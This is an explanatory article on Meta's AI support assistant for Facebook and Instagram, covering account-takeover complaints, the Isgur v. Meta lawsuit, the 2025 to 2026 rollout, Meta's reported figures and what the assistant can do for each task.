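# The Meta AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram: what it does and how it was rolled out

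## How Facebook and Instagram users got help before December 2025

The Meta AI support assistant is a chatbot in Meta's Facebook and Instagram apps that answers questions about a user's account and makes some requested changes itself. Meta began testing it on Facebook in December 2025 and released it widely on 19 March 2026. Both dates come from Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, an announcement posted in December and updated in March. In the December version, Meta conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations". By then, 41 attorneys general had written to Meta to complain about hijacked accounts and the lack of help for their owners, and a group of users had sued the company.

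### The channels

The earlier system consisted mostly of software and written text, partly because Meta's revenue per user left little money for telephone support. Lawyers for the plaintiff in *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a proposed class action over hacked accounts, put Facebook's audience at about 3.05 billion people a month and Meta's worldwide revenue per user at $40.60 for all of 2023.

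Users started with the Help Center, Meta's library of help articles on the web and in the apps. An article might explain where to find a privacy setting so that users could change it themselves. For problems they couldn't fix, Meta provided forms for reporting scams, impostors and hacked accounts, some of which required a copy of an identity document. People who couldn't log in went through an automated recovery process, in which they had to prove they owned the account to get back in. Users who disagreed with Meta's decision to take down a post or shut an account could appeal to have Meta review it.

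People mostly had to pay to contact a member of staff. In February 2023 Meta announced Meta Verified, a monthly subscription that included a blue badge and access to a real person for common account problems. At launch it cost $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through the phone apps, and subscribers had to prove their identity with a government document. There was also an unofficial route. Isgur's lawyers cite a November 2022 report in The Verge that Meta had disciplined dozens of workers for giving outsiders a private way to recover accounts.

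Many of the reporting tools were inside the apps and required a login. People who had lost their accounts could therefore use only the few that worked without one, while someone who wanted to change a notification setting could use them all.

### Forgotten, hacked and disabled accounts

Account recovery is how a person who can't log in proves that an account is theirs and gets back into it. The difficulty depends on why they can't log in.

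A forgotten password is the easy case to resolve. The user enters an email address or phone number, and the system sends a password reset link to a contact address already on file. Anyone who opens the link can set a new password, so the process checks only that the person controls that address and relies on the assumption that they own the account.

Someone who hacks into an account usually changes its password. Isgur's lawyers say the common methods are guessing the password, stealing the browser cookies that keep a user logged in, tricking the user with a fake login page (phishing), and posing as Meta support staff. The standard defence against a stolen password is two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second check at login, such as a code from the user's phone or an authenticator app.

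Meta disables an account when it believes the user broke a rule. The remedy is an appeal, since a password reset link can't reverse Meta's decision. Some of these decisions are mistakes. According to Ammon News' *Meta centralizes Facebook and Instagram support, tests AI support assistant*, a reprint of a December 2025 TechCrunch report, thousands of users were complaining that they had wrongly lost accounts or Pages because of Meta's systems, with no sign that a human had reviewed either the decision or their request for help. Users had set up a Reddit forum that year for people suing Meta over the losses.

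Hacked accounts often end up disabled. One user told a state attorney general's office that a hacker had taken over a personal account and its business pages in April 2023 and run inappropriate ads, for which Meta suspended the account. The ads also charged $500 to the business's bank account. The user got the money back but lost contact with customers, and heard nothing after sending in the form and ID that Facebook asked for. To get back in, the user needed both to recover the account from the hacker and to have the suspension lifted. Meta's published policy also allowed it to disable or delete an account that appeared hacked if it couldn't confirm who owned it within a year.

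### What happens when the hacker changes the email address and phone number

Suppose a hacker gets a woman's Facebook password by phishing. He logs in, replaces her email address and phone number with his own, and sets a new password. He may also turn on two-factor authentication, linked to his phone. This can take a few minutes.

Facebook may send a notice of the change to her old email address, but by the time she reads it her password has stopped working. The forgotten-password screen offers to send a reset link to the contact details on file, which are now the hacker's, and her old email address no longer matches any account. Even if she got the new password, the login page would ask for a 2FA code that only the hacker's phone can produce.

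A user locked out of a hacked account could not report the hack through the usual menu, because that menu was inside the account. The remaining option was to upload an identity document through a form that worked without a login. The document helped only if the account still had something trustworthy to compare it with, and a hacker could change that too. One victim reported that the intruder had replaced the profile picture.

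None of this requires a bug. The recovery flow checks for access to an inbox, a phone and a password, and the hacker has all three, so he passes as the owner and she can't prove the account is hers. A human agent or software could also consider other evidence, such as the account's history or the fact that every contact detail changed in one evening from an unfamiliar device. But any process that accepts weaker proof from a real owner also accepts it from a convincing impostor, and Meta would have to get this right for people it can't easily identify. Meta's critics tend to overlook how hard this problem is.

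### The attorneys general's letter

The best figures on how often users couldn't resolve account problems come from outside Meta. On 5 March 2024, the attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia sent Jennifer Newstead, then Meta's chief legal officer, a letter about Facebook and Instagram, published by the National Association of Attorneys General as *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024). According to the letter, the New York attorney general's office received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023. It received another 128 in January 2024 alone, nearly twice the 2023 monthly average.

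Four other states reported only percentage increases from 2022 to 2023: 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois. These are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. In a small state like Vermont, a rise from 5 complaints to 42 would be a 740% increase. New York's raw numbers are more informative, though they also count complaints rather than takeovers. Few people with a stolen account think of writing to the attorney general, and the number who do may grow as more people hear that they can. But that seems unlikely to fully explain New York's more than tenfold rise, and complaints rose in the other states too.

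The quoted complaints are more informative about the support system than the totals because they describe what people tried. One user, whose email address and phone number the hacker had removed, found that the online methods were "all dead-ends". Another had reported the hijacked account "in every way possible", and friends had reported it as a fake, only to learn that it didn't break Facebook's rules. The owner of an Instagram business account had written letters and filled in the Help Center's forms but received no answer to either. The offices selected these complaints to make a point, so they can't show how often recovery worked, but they do show users repeatedly following the steps that Meta provides without result.

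The attorneys general asked Meta to spend substantially more on preventing takeovers and responding to victims. They also asked for data, including the number of takeovers over the previous five years and Meta's staffing for handling them. They were irritated partly because the complaints were taking up their own staff's time, and wrote, "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company."

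### Did the layoffs cause it?

Meta announced in November 2022 that it would cut about 11,000 jobs, around 13% of its workforce, and in March 2023 that it would cut another 10,000. The attorneys general noted that complaints rose at about the time of the 2022 cuts, which reportedly affected security, privacy and integrity staff, but said they could not be completely certain of any connection.

Isgur's lawyers allege that the 2023 cuts were concentrated in customer service and support, and that Meta "decimated" its support team to save money, leaving users with automated systems that went in circles. They call the jump in complaints "predictable and immediate".

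The timing of the layoffs fits the increases in the four states that compared 2022 with 2023, but the layoffs seem to explain at most part of the problem. New York's comparison begins in 2019, and the letter has no figures for the years between, so some of that increase may have come well before the layoffs. One user quoted in the letter lost a 15-year-old account on 10 April 2022, seven months before the first cuts, and had been writing to Meta without reply ever since. Isgur's lawyers themselves cite a BuzzFeed News article from August 2021 about influencers going to desperate lengths to get their Instagram accounts back. The CNBC report they rely on for the cuts to customer service has a headline about influencers and businesses with nobody left to call. Those customers had contacts at Meta before the cuts, but it's much less clear that ordinary users with personal accounts ever did.

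The layoffs probably weakened a support system that was already limited. Measuring how much would require Meta's own figures on staffing and account recovery. The attorneys general asked about staffing, but not about how many users got their accounts back.

### Isgur v. Meta

Sara Isgur, a Facebook user in San Diego who had made real estate connections there, filed her complaint in federal court in San Francisco on 18 September 2024. The following is her account, which no court has tested.

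On the evening of 21 June 2023 a hacker took over her Facebook and Instagram accounts and immediately changed the password, email address and phone number. Facebook notified her of the change, but when she tried to log in, she couldn't. That evening she went through the automated options available without a login and submitted a copy of her driver's licence. The next day she reported the hack from her partner's account. She then found a phone number for Facebook's headquarters online, left a message, and later sent a letter there. She says none of these attempts got her a reply or her account back.

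Meanwhile, the hacker was using the account. About a week later, a friend phoned to say that she had followed a link on Isgur's page and given her email address, phone number and list of contacts. The friend had become suspicious only when the person posing as Isgur asked for her Social Security number. Other friends reported the account to Facebook, and the hacker posted the scam at least twice more. In late October, Isgur learned that a cousin had died on the 6th and that she had missed his memorial service, because the family had shared the news only on Facebook.

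Isgur sued for breach of contract and under California's Unfair Competition Law, on behalf of everyone in the United States who had lost a personal, non-commercial Facebook account and had not regained it after March 2023. The class does not cover Instagram accounts or business pages. Meta's terms limit its liability to $100 or whatever the user has paid it in the past year, whichever is greater. Isgur's lawyers argued that Meta had therefore set $100 as the amount it owes for breaking its promises, and asked for that sum for each member of the class. They estimated that the class includes at least hundreds of thousands of people, which would bring the total to tens of millions of dollars. They also asked for an order requiring Meta to provide support to people who lose access to their accounts.

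It is difficult to show that Meta broke a promise, because its terms commit it to "work hard" to keep its services secure and available, and it could do that and still fail. Judge William Orrick seemed receptive to the plaintiffs at first. At a hearing in October 2025, he said he would tentatively deny most of Meta's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Unlikely to Escape Hacked Facebook Account Class Action* (2025). On 26 January 2026, he dismissed all the claims because the plaintiffs had not identified which promises Meta had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). But he let them try again, and he rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service ruled out such a lawsuit.

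The plaintiffs' third amended complaint relies on a different part of the contract. Users give Meta a licence to use what they post, and the terms refer to deleting content "at any time". The plaintiffs argue that a person whose account a hacker controls can't delete anything, so Meta keeps using and profiting from content the owner can't withdraw. In April, Meta argued that its terms don't guarantee access to an account or an unconditional right to delete data, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026). In a reply filed by the end of June, it added that "at any time" is not an unlimited guarantee and that deleting content doesn't end the licence in the way the plaintiffs suppose, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026).

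These are arguments about what the contract means. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so Meta has not yet had to show how its recovery system treated Isgur or anyone else. In mid-July 2026 Orrick indicated that the claims would probably go forward this time (Yuan, 2026, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*). He had also leaned toward letting them proceed in October 2025, but dismissed them three months later.

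## December 2025: a single support hub and a first test of the assistant

On 4 December 2025, while Judge Orrick was still deciding whether to dismiss Isgur's lawsuit, Meta announced changes to its support, which it admitted had fallen short. The main one was the Support hub, a page in the Facebook and Instagram apps that gathers tools for reporting problems, finding answers and recovering accounts. Meta began releasing it worldwide that day on iOS and Android. The hub included a search tool that used Meta AI to answer questions. Meta also said it was testing an AI support assistant, at first only on Facebook.

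### The hub, the search tool and the assistant

The hub mostly brought existing tools together, but it also told users more about their own accounts. Social Media Today reported, based on Meta's sample screens, that it would list possible account problems, track reports the user had sent, and suggest common questions to ask the AI. A screenshot on Meta's *Account recovery & support* web page shows a menu with entries for profile help, payouts, and updates and reports. Tracking would at least let someone who had reported an impostor see that Meta had the report, though it wouldn't ensure that anyone acted on it.

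The search tool let users ask about an account problem or one of Meta's policies in a chat, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*. Previously, they had to find the right Help Center article and work out which part applied to them. Meta described the tool only as a way to find quick answers, and gave no sign that it could change a setting or reopen an account.

Meta promised that the assistant would give "instant, personalized help" with recovering an account, updating settings or managing a profile. It said it was testing the assistant "on Facebook globally", but a spokesperson told Engadget that the assistant was in the "early stages of testing" and that only some Facebook users around the world could open it from the hub. Engadget couldn't tell how the assistant would work or whether it would ever pass anyone to a Meta employee. It was also unclear from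 the announcement whether the assistant would make changes itself or just explain how to make them.

A day after the announcement, eWEEK's *Meta Turns to AI for Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) described the tool under the subheading "An assistant that's actually working", but Meta had published no results from the test, so nobody outside the company could know whether it worked. eWEEK also presented the video selfie, a way for locked-out users to prove their identity, as one of the assistant's features, although Meta had listed it separately, among its changes to account recovery.

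### What each recovery check proves

For people who couldn't log in, the recovery changes mattered more than the hub. To get her account back, the woman whose hacker replaced her email address, phone number and password needs evidence of ownership that he hasn't changed.

An account owner's phone may provide some evidence of who she is. Meta said its systems had become better at recognising the device a person usually uses and the places they usually use it. A hacker in another country may have her password, but he doesn't have the phone she has used for years and isn't in the town where she lives. Still, a familiar phone in a familiar place is only indirect evidence of who is holding it. The systems may mistake an ex-partner who still lives in the house for the owner, and they will fail to recognise an owner who has lost her phone while travelling.

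The video selfie is more direct evidence, because it ties the request to a face. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), the company began testing it in October 2024 and announced in March 2025 that the option would soon reach the UK, the EU and South Korea. Previously, Meta had required owners of accounts it thought had been hacked to upload an official ID or a certificate with their name on it.

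Meta's help page *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains how the check works. Software converts the face in the video into an embedding, a numerical representation of its features, and compares it with embeddings made from photos the user has uploaded to their profile. If they match, Meta usually confirms the person's identity in about a minute. If they don't, or if the person declines facial recognition, Meta may review the selfie manually or ask for another kind of proof. Meta asks for consent each time and deletes the embeddings after the comparison. It also says it may need to regenerate them later to check that the technology is working, which implies that it keeps the video for at least a while.

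A match shows that the person in the video looks like the person in the account's photos, which helps only if those photos show the owner. If the account has only pictures of a dog or a shop's logo, the software has no face to compare. On Facebook, a hacker who replaces the profile picture doesn't necessarily defeat the check, because Meta also compares the video with previous profile photos. But the software would have to discount photos added since the takeover, or a hacker could upload a photo of himself and match it.

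In 2024 Meta argued that hackers would find the video selfie harder to abuse than identity documents, but acknowledged that they would keep trying. This is plausible because a forger needs only one convincing image of a document, but it depends on how well the software detects faked video. Meta doesn't address this in either of its two descriptions.

Meta also said it had improved the text and email alerts it sends about risky activity. An alert warns the owner that someone else may be using her account, ideally before that person has finished taking it over, but it doesn't prove anything about who is asking for the account. When someone changes the email address on an account, Meta also sends the old address a link that reverses the change, according to Meta's *If your account was hacked*. Clicking the link shows control of an inbox that was on the account before the change, which is much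 better evidence of ownership than control of the address the hacker has just added. The woman in the example may be able to recover her account if she finds the message and still controls her old inbox, but if the hacker has also got into her email, he can delete the message before she sees it.

The remaining change, which Meta called "smarter, adaptive recovery flows", determines which of these proofs a person has to give. Meta said only that these flows, the series of screens someone goes through to get back in, would adjust to the person's situation, with clearer guidance and simpler verification. For instance, the system might ask for a code from someone who has forgotten a password on their usual phone, and for a selfie from someone using an unfamiliar phone an hour after all the account's contact details changed. That would spare most owners a lot of trouble, but it would also give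 hackers a reason to look for the situation that requires the least proof.

### The two 30% figures

Meta said that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by more than 30% worldwide over the past year. It also said that the "relative success rate" of hacked-account recovery in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% during 2025.

"Relative" here means that the new success rate was more than 1.3 times the old one, which could be true of systems with very different success rates. The numbers below are invented to show the range.

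| Invented example | Success rate before | Success rate after | Owners still locked out, per 1,000 who try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery often works | 40% | 52% | 600, falling to 480 |
| Recovery rarely works | 10% | 13% | 900, falling to 870 |

Both rows show a 30% relative rise, but in the first, 120 more people in every thousand get their accounts back, compared with 30 more in the second. Meta didn't publish the starting rate, so readers can't tell which row is closer to the real figures.

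It also didn't define success. The rate might cover everyone whose account was hacked, only those who started the recovery process, or only those who submitted proof. Which group Meta counted could change the result a great deal. If Meta made the recovery page easier to find, more people with difficult cases might try it and lower the rate. If the software turned those people away at the first screen and Meta counted only those who got further, the rate would rise even though no more people had recovered their accounts.

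Meta didn't give a starting number for the fall in hacks either, so the attorneys general still couldn't tell from it how many takeovers there had been. Meta can count only the hacks it identifies. If it misses the same share every year, the percentage is still accurate, but a change in how it detects or classifies hacks could change the percentage even if hackers did nothing differently.

There is little outside data to check Meta's reported improvement against. In Britain, reports of hacked email and social media accounts rose by 31%, from 29,703 in the year to June 2024 to 38,945 in the year to June 2025, according to the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket (2025). It combined incident reports from Action Fraud, the national fraud-reporting centre, and two other organisations. These figures don't show the improvement, but they don't contradict it either, because they cover a single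 country, include email accounts and every social network, and depend on how many victims report.

Both figures cover a period before Meta launched the hub, and the assistant was still in early testing with some Facebook users when Meta published them, so neither measures the assistant's effect. Meta presented the fall in hacks alongside its systems for blocking suspicious logins, and the rise in recoveries alongside its changes to the recovery process. Several outlets misreported the figures. iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Unified Support Hub for Facebook, Instagram* (2025) credited the new support system with the fall in hacks, although the hub had only just launched. The South African technology site Stuff reported the fall in hacks as applying to the US and Canada, but Meta had claimed it was worldwide.

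Meta said that AI was helping it disable fewer accounts by mistake, and that appeals for disabled accounts now had fewer steps, with AI assistance in eligible cases. It gave no figures to go with this, such as how many accounts it had wrongly disabled or how many appeals succeeded.

### A help page behind the login screen

Engadget noted that a hub inside the app might not help much if you can't get into your account. A locked-out user could open it from a friend's account, much as Isgur had used her partner's to report the hack, but it would show the state of the friend's account. When Engadget raised the problem, a Meta spokesperson pointed to the company's external recovery tool, a web page for people who have lost access.

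That is a reasonable answer for some hacking victims, who can open the page in a browser and may have more ways to prove who they are than before, through the selfie and device checks. But they still need proof that Meta's software will accept, and the announcement didn't mention a person they could talk to if it turns them down. Engadget still considered a Meta Verified subscription the most reliable route to live help, but noted that many subscribers found its chat service unable to handle more complex problems. It also reported that some users had found suing Meta in small claims court more dependable than using the company's automated support.

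Other writers' reactions mostly depended on how much they expected from automated support. Social Media Today was fairly sympathetic, arguing that Meta can't hire enough staff for more than 3 billion users and that software that understands plainly worded questions should help, within limits. Stuff called the plan "hiring fewer humans to do a worse job". A writer at PhoneArena, who had recently watched Meta's systems do nothing about a hijacked Instagram account, said he would stay sceptical until he saw an effect.

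TechIssuesToday wrote that the tools might speed things up for hacking victims but questioned whether they would help people whose accounts Meta had wrongly suspended. In June 2025 the site had reported that a wave of bans had locked out thousands of legitimate users. By its account, Meta at first denied a wider problem and later admitted that its AI had flagged accounts incorrectly, and many of those users were still trying to get back in that December. Better proof of identity does little for them, because the dispute is usually about whether they broke a rule.

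Cindy Soler was in this position in March 2026, when WABI's *Facebook account disabled?* (2026) reported on her case. After 17 years on Facebook, she got a message saying her account was permanently disabled, although she said she had done nothing wrong. She had earlier received a text, presented as a Facebook security alert, saying her account had probably been hacked. It's unclear whether Meta or a scammer sent it. She also lost access to other apps that she logged into through Facebook, including one that gave her cash back on petrol. Meta's spokesperson responded by describing the new hub. Soler was still locked out when the report came out, and said people in her situation needed "more of like a human-to-human interaction".

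Later that month, users with disabled accounts told PiunikaWeb (2026) that even appealing required them to log in with the disabled account. The notice on a disabled account mentioned an appeal, but the links produced an error. Some had reached live support through Meta Verified but heard only that the decision was final, not which rule they had broken. Joseph Rooks, a content strategist who said he had lost his Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts without notice on 27 March, complained to the Washington state attorney general's office and began preparing a formal demand letter to Meta.

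## March 2026: who could use the assistant, and where

Meta released the support assistant to most of the world eight days before Rooks lost his accounts. It announced the release at 9 a.m. Pacific time on 19 March 2026, in an update to its December post and in a longer announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. At the top of the longer announcement, Meta (2026) said it was rolling the assistant out "globally on Facebook and Instagram", but it narrowed that claim about 28 hours later.

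### Where "globally" didn't apply

In the revised text, dated 1:30 p.m. on 20 March, Meta said the assistant was going to "countries and territories where Meta AI is currently available". Meta AI is the company's general chatbot, a separate product that people use for things like recommendations and generating images. People could therefore get the assistant's help with an account only where Meta had launched the chatbot. Meta said only that it had made the edit "to reflect availability".

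Meta corrected the body of the announcement but left "globally" in the summary at the top, and the word was still on Meta's product page for the assistant in September. News outlets had already repeated it. Business Today's *Meta brings AI support assistant for faster Facebook and Instagram fixes* (2026), published about 17 hours before the correction, described the release as global and the help for locked-out users as US-only, although Meta had included Canada.

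Around the time of the release, Meta said the chatbot was available in "more than 200 countries and territories" but didn't list the ones it had left out. The standard international list of country codes has 249 entries, including Antarctica and several uninhabited islands, so Meta probably left out fewer than 50 places.

But South Korea, which has about 52 million people, was one of the missing places. Joo (2026), in *"Finally landing in Korea"... Meta AI joins the AI chatbot battle*, reported on 14 May that Koreans could now use Meta AI, though only through its own app and website, with Facebook and Instagram to follow. Under the corrected wording, Korean users had no support assistant in March. It is unclear whether they qualified in May, because Meta wrote of places where Meta AI is "currently available on the Facebook and Instagram apps". This could mean that the chatbot has to be in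 those apps first, or it could describe where the assistant would appear.

Meta AI was already available in Taiwan by March 2026. It had launched there in November 2025, according to *Meta AI is now officially live in Taiwan* (Rocky, 2025). Before that, people in Taiwan needed a VPN, software that makes a connection appear to come from another country, to use it.

The release almost certainly reached the UK and the EU, although Meta mentioned neither. Meta AI launched in the UK in October 2024, on the web and inside Facebook and Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta AI will launch in six more countries today, including the UK*. Meta was still withholding its latest AI model from the EU at the time, according to 9to5Mac (2024). In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta announced a launch in 41 European countries, including those in the EU. That launch also put the chatbot in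 the Facebook and Instagram apps, so the UK and the EU both meet Meta's condition on either reading of the sentence.

Meta announced no EU exception in March 2026, although one would have been unsurprising given that history. *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, a report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, does not mention an exception for Ireland. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because RTÉ published the report on the day of the release, before the correction.

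### Which apps, and for whom

The table shows what Meta had announced by 20 March.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| iOS and Android apps | Yes | Yes |
| Help Center on desktop | Yes | Yes |
| Answers to questions | Yes | Yes |
| Actions | Yes, for "a growing set of requests" | Promised for "the future" |
| Logged-in users | Where Meta AI was available | Where Meta AI was available |
| Logged-out users | "Select cases" in the US and Canada | "Select cases" in the US and Canada |

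An action is a change or report that the assistant submits itself, such as an update to a profile setting. On Instagram, a logged-in user who asked how to make a profile private could get an explanation but had to change the setting by hand. Meta gave no date for bringing actions to Instagram, and its product page still listed them as "coming soon" in September. It's unclear whether Facebook's actions worked in the desktop Help Center, because Meta said only that they worked "directly within Facebook".

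The people in the attorneys general's letter mainly needed to know what the assistant could do for someone who couldn't log in. Anyone can open the Help Center in a browser without an account, but Meta offered the assistant's login help only in "select cases", a phrase it didn't define. Meta promised to add "other types of account access situations", which suggests it was selecting cases by the type of problem rather than, say, picking users at random. Forgotten passwords would be the natural place to start, but that is a guess.

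This first stage included Instagram, even though the assistant couldn't yet carry out actions there for people who were logged in. Meta didn't explain whether the assistant was already sending reset links or codes on Instagram or only guiding people through the existing recovery screens.

Meta had good reason to limit the rollout at first, because a logged-out user hasn't yet proved who they are. That spring, attackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for locked-out Instagram users.

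### Finding the assistant, and spotting a fake one

On Facebook, the assistant is in the "Help & Settings" menu. On Instagram, it is under "More Info and Support" in "Settings and Activity". Users can also reach it through the Support hub in both apps. They describe the problem in ordinary words, and Meta says the reply takes into account their account, device and recent activity.

Meta said the assistant would work in "all languages supported by Facebook and Instagram", without listing them. In March 2026, it listed only 12 languages for text chats with Meta AI, its general chatbot, counting Hindi once although it appears in two scripts. Polish wasn't among them, but Facebook has a Polish version, so the support assistant should have worked in Polish. Meta published nothing about whether the assistant's answers are as good in Polish as in English.

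Meta also warns that only a user can start a chat with the assistant, and tells people to look out for emails and messages from impostors. In a typical scam, someone writes to a user as "Meta support", claims that the account is about to be disabled, and sends a link to fix the problem. The link opens a fake login page, or a chat in which the scammer asks for the password and the 2FA code. An official AI assistant makes this approach more believable, since a user who has heard of it may not be surprised when it seems to get in touch. Under Meta's rule, users can tell that a chat is fake if the "assistant" started it, however genuine it looks.

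But the rule covers only chats with the assistant. Meta does send real texts and emails about risky activity, so Cindy Soler couldn't have used the rule to tell whether the text saying her account had probably been hacked was genuine. It is safer to ignore the link and open the app, where Meta posts updates on any report the user has filed. The rule also doesn't protect someone who searches online for a Meta support number and finds a scammer's, because that person starts the conversation.

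### Fast replies and happy respondents

Meta said the assistant replies "typically in under five seconds", although it left out "typically" in the update to the December post. Meta also said this speed dramatically reduced waiting compared with searching the Help Center or looking for answers on other websites.

That comparison is strange because a Help Center search also returns its results within seconds. Working through the articles is the slow part, and a quick reply saves that time only if it's correct and fits the user's problem. In the worst waits in the attorneys general's letter, users were waiting for anyone at Meta to reply, as was the user who lost a 15-year-old account in April 2022.

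Almost any chatbot can reply in seconds, even when it has nothing useful to offer. If a hacker has replaced a user's email address and phone number, the assistant might take four seconds to tell her to check her inbox for a reset link. Meta could count that as a fast reply, but she would still be locked out. The resolution rate, the share of people with a problem who get it solved, is a better measure, but Meta didn't publish one. It would also need a careful definition, because a company could count a problem as solved whenever the user stops asking, even if the user gave up.

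Meta also claimed that a majority of the people who gave feedback reported a positive experience. It didn't say what percentage that was, how many people responded, or what it asked them.

People who choose to leave feedback can also differ a lot from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant and it solves the problem for 400 of them. If a fifth of those 400 leave a good rating and one in twenty of the other 600 leave a bad one, Meta has 80 good ratings and 30 bad ones. It could then truthfully report that 73% of respondents were happy, even though the assistant had failed 60% of its users. The ratings could also make the assistant look worse than it is, because angry customers are sometimes the keenest to respond. Without the response rates, nobody outside Meta can tell which way the ratings are skewed.

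The feedback Meta had by 19 March may not represent all users, because much of it presumably came from logged-in users in the Facebook test, many of whom probably had fairly easy questions about settings or notifications. People with hacked or disabled accounts had the most to complain about, but most of them couldn't open the assistant to rate it.

Meta gave no figures for support comparable to those in the other half of the same announcement, which was about using AI to find posts and accounts that break its rules. There, Meta said that early tests of new systems had caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found before, and had cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%.

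### Fewer outside moderators

In one of those tests, according to Meta, the AI stopped an account takeover after noticing that someone had logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might see nothing wrong with any one of these actions, but together they look a lot like the theft of the woman's account in the earlier example. Stopping the hacker at that point would help her more than a good recovery process afterwards.

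Meta planned to expand these systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and to rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of the companies Meta had paid to review posts. The plan concerned content moderators, and Meta didn't say that the assistant would replace support workers. RTÉ noted that a week earlier Reuters had reported that Meta was planning layoffs of 20% or more. A Meta Ireland spokesperson dismissed this as "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". Meta said that people would keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but didn't promise that a person would read every appeal.

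## What the assistant can do, task by task

Meta's product page sorts the support assistant's tasks into four groups. Most of the tasks are routine, such as changing a privacy setting or reporting a fake profile, and they don't include deciding appeals. Meta promises on the page to resolve account problems "from start to finish", but the assistant does much more of the work on some tasks than on others.

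### Answers, guidance and actions

The product page describes three levels of help: the assistant can answer a question, guide the user through steps, or take an action itself.

Suppose a woman's phone buzzes every time an old schoolfriend posts on Facebook. If the assistant gave an answer, it would tell her which notification setting causes this. If it gave guidance, it would tell her where to find the setting and what to tap so she could change it herself. If it took an action, it would change the setting for her.

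Wrong instructions mostly waste users' time, and users will usually notice them quickly because the menu they mention isn't there. But if the assistant changes the wrong setting, users may not find out until they have missed a week of messages.

Some actions only start a process. A new notification setting works as soon as the assistant saves it, but a report about a fake profile goes to Meta for review, so the profile is still up after the assistant files the report.

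Meta's descriptions don't clearly separate these levels. Its March announcement listed requests on which the assistant could "take action", but one of them, making it easier to see why Meta had taken a post down, is an explanation. The product page adds tasks that the announcement didn't mention, such as setting up 2FA, without saying whether the assistant does them or explains them. No reporter seems to have published a hands-on test that would show which it does.

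The table covers Facebook. On Instagram, Meta still described the tasks as "coming soon" in late November 2026. Entries marked "inferred" are based on how such tasks normally work, because Meta's description is inconclusive.

| Group | Task | Level of help | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Reset a password | Action | Choose a new password (inferred) |
| Security | Set up 2FA | Guidance (inferred) | Link a phone or authenticator app and enter a code (inferred) |
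| Security | Regain access to an account | Unclear | Prove ownership |
| Reporting | Report a scam or an impostor | Action | Identify the post or profile and complete a form (inferred) |
| Reporting | Report harmful content | Action | Identify the content and complete a form (inferred) |
| Reporting | Track a report | Answer | Wait for Meta's decision |
| Settings | Manage privacy | Action | Choose who can see what |
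| Settings | Change notifications | Action (inferred) | Choose which ones to receive |
| Settings | Update the profile | Action | Supply the new details |
| Settings | Change contact details | Action (inferred) | Supply the new details and confirm them (inferred) |
| Content decisions | Find out why Meta removed a post | Answer | Decide whether to challenge the removal |
| Content decisions | Learn the appeal options | Answer | Request a review, if Meta offers one |
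| Content decisions | Track an appeal | Answer | Wait for Meta's decision |

### Passwords, 2FA and lost accounts

A password reset is easiest for someone who is still logged in. Many people stay logged in on their phones for years and only realize they have forgotten the password when they try to log in on a new laptop. Meta's screenshot for the security tasks shows a dialog box with options for changing the password. The user presumably chooses the new password there or on a page the box opens.

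The assistant can't set up two-factor authentication alone, because the user has to link a phone or an authenticator app. It might help the user choose between the two and open the right screen. Meta also recommends passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint, face or device PIN, and a Security Checkup that looks for weak points in an account. Neither is on the assistant's task list, but users can presumably still ask about both, since Meta says the assistant answers any question.

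"Help you regain access to your account" is the vaguest item on the list. If a hacker has replaced a user's email address and phone number, the assistant might help by linking to the recovery page and explaining the video selfie. That would be useful if the user didn't know about these options, but they would still have to prove to Meta that the account is theirs.

She should also get less personal advice than a logged-in user, because the assistant has to assume the account is hers to tailor its help to it. If it told a logged-out stranger which email address was on file, or when someone last changed the password, it would be giving a hacker information about the victim. A careful assistant would therefore have to give vague answers to logged-out users like her, even though they most need specific help.

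### Reporting a post or a profile

To report a Facebook post by hand, a user taps the three dots at its top right and selects the option to report it. Facebook then sends a message titled "We received your report" to the user's Support Inbox. Both steps come from *Finding your Facebook ID*, a guide by Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes over platforms' decisions.

With the assistant, the user describes the problem in the chat instead. Meta's screenshot shows that the process still includes a report submission form, inside the chat window. The assistant saves little time for someone who already knows about the three-dot menu, but it could save more for someone who can't find the right menu or doesn't know whether a stranger using their photos counts as a scam, impersonation or something else.

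Meta decides what to do about a report, whoever files it. The attorneys general's letter describes friends who reported a hijacked account as a fake. They had no trouble sending the report, so an easier form wouldn't have helped them. An easier form might even slow things down for everyone if people used it to send Meta many more mistaken or malicious reports.

The assistant can also track a report, which should save the user from looking through the Support Inbox. How useful this is depends on what Meta records. If Meta records only the date it received the report, the assistant can't tell the user anything else.

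People can sometimes appeal when Meta leaves up a post they reported, according to *Appealed content*, Meta's description of its appeals process, last updated in November 2022. They can also take the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, which asks for the date and time of the original report and tells them to find these in the Support Inbox message. Meta hasn't said whether a report made through the assistant produces the same message.

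### Changing a setting

The assistant is most likely to complete requests to change settings, such as hiding posts or turning off notifications, because users can make these decisions without review by anyone at Meta.

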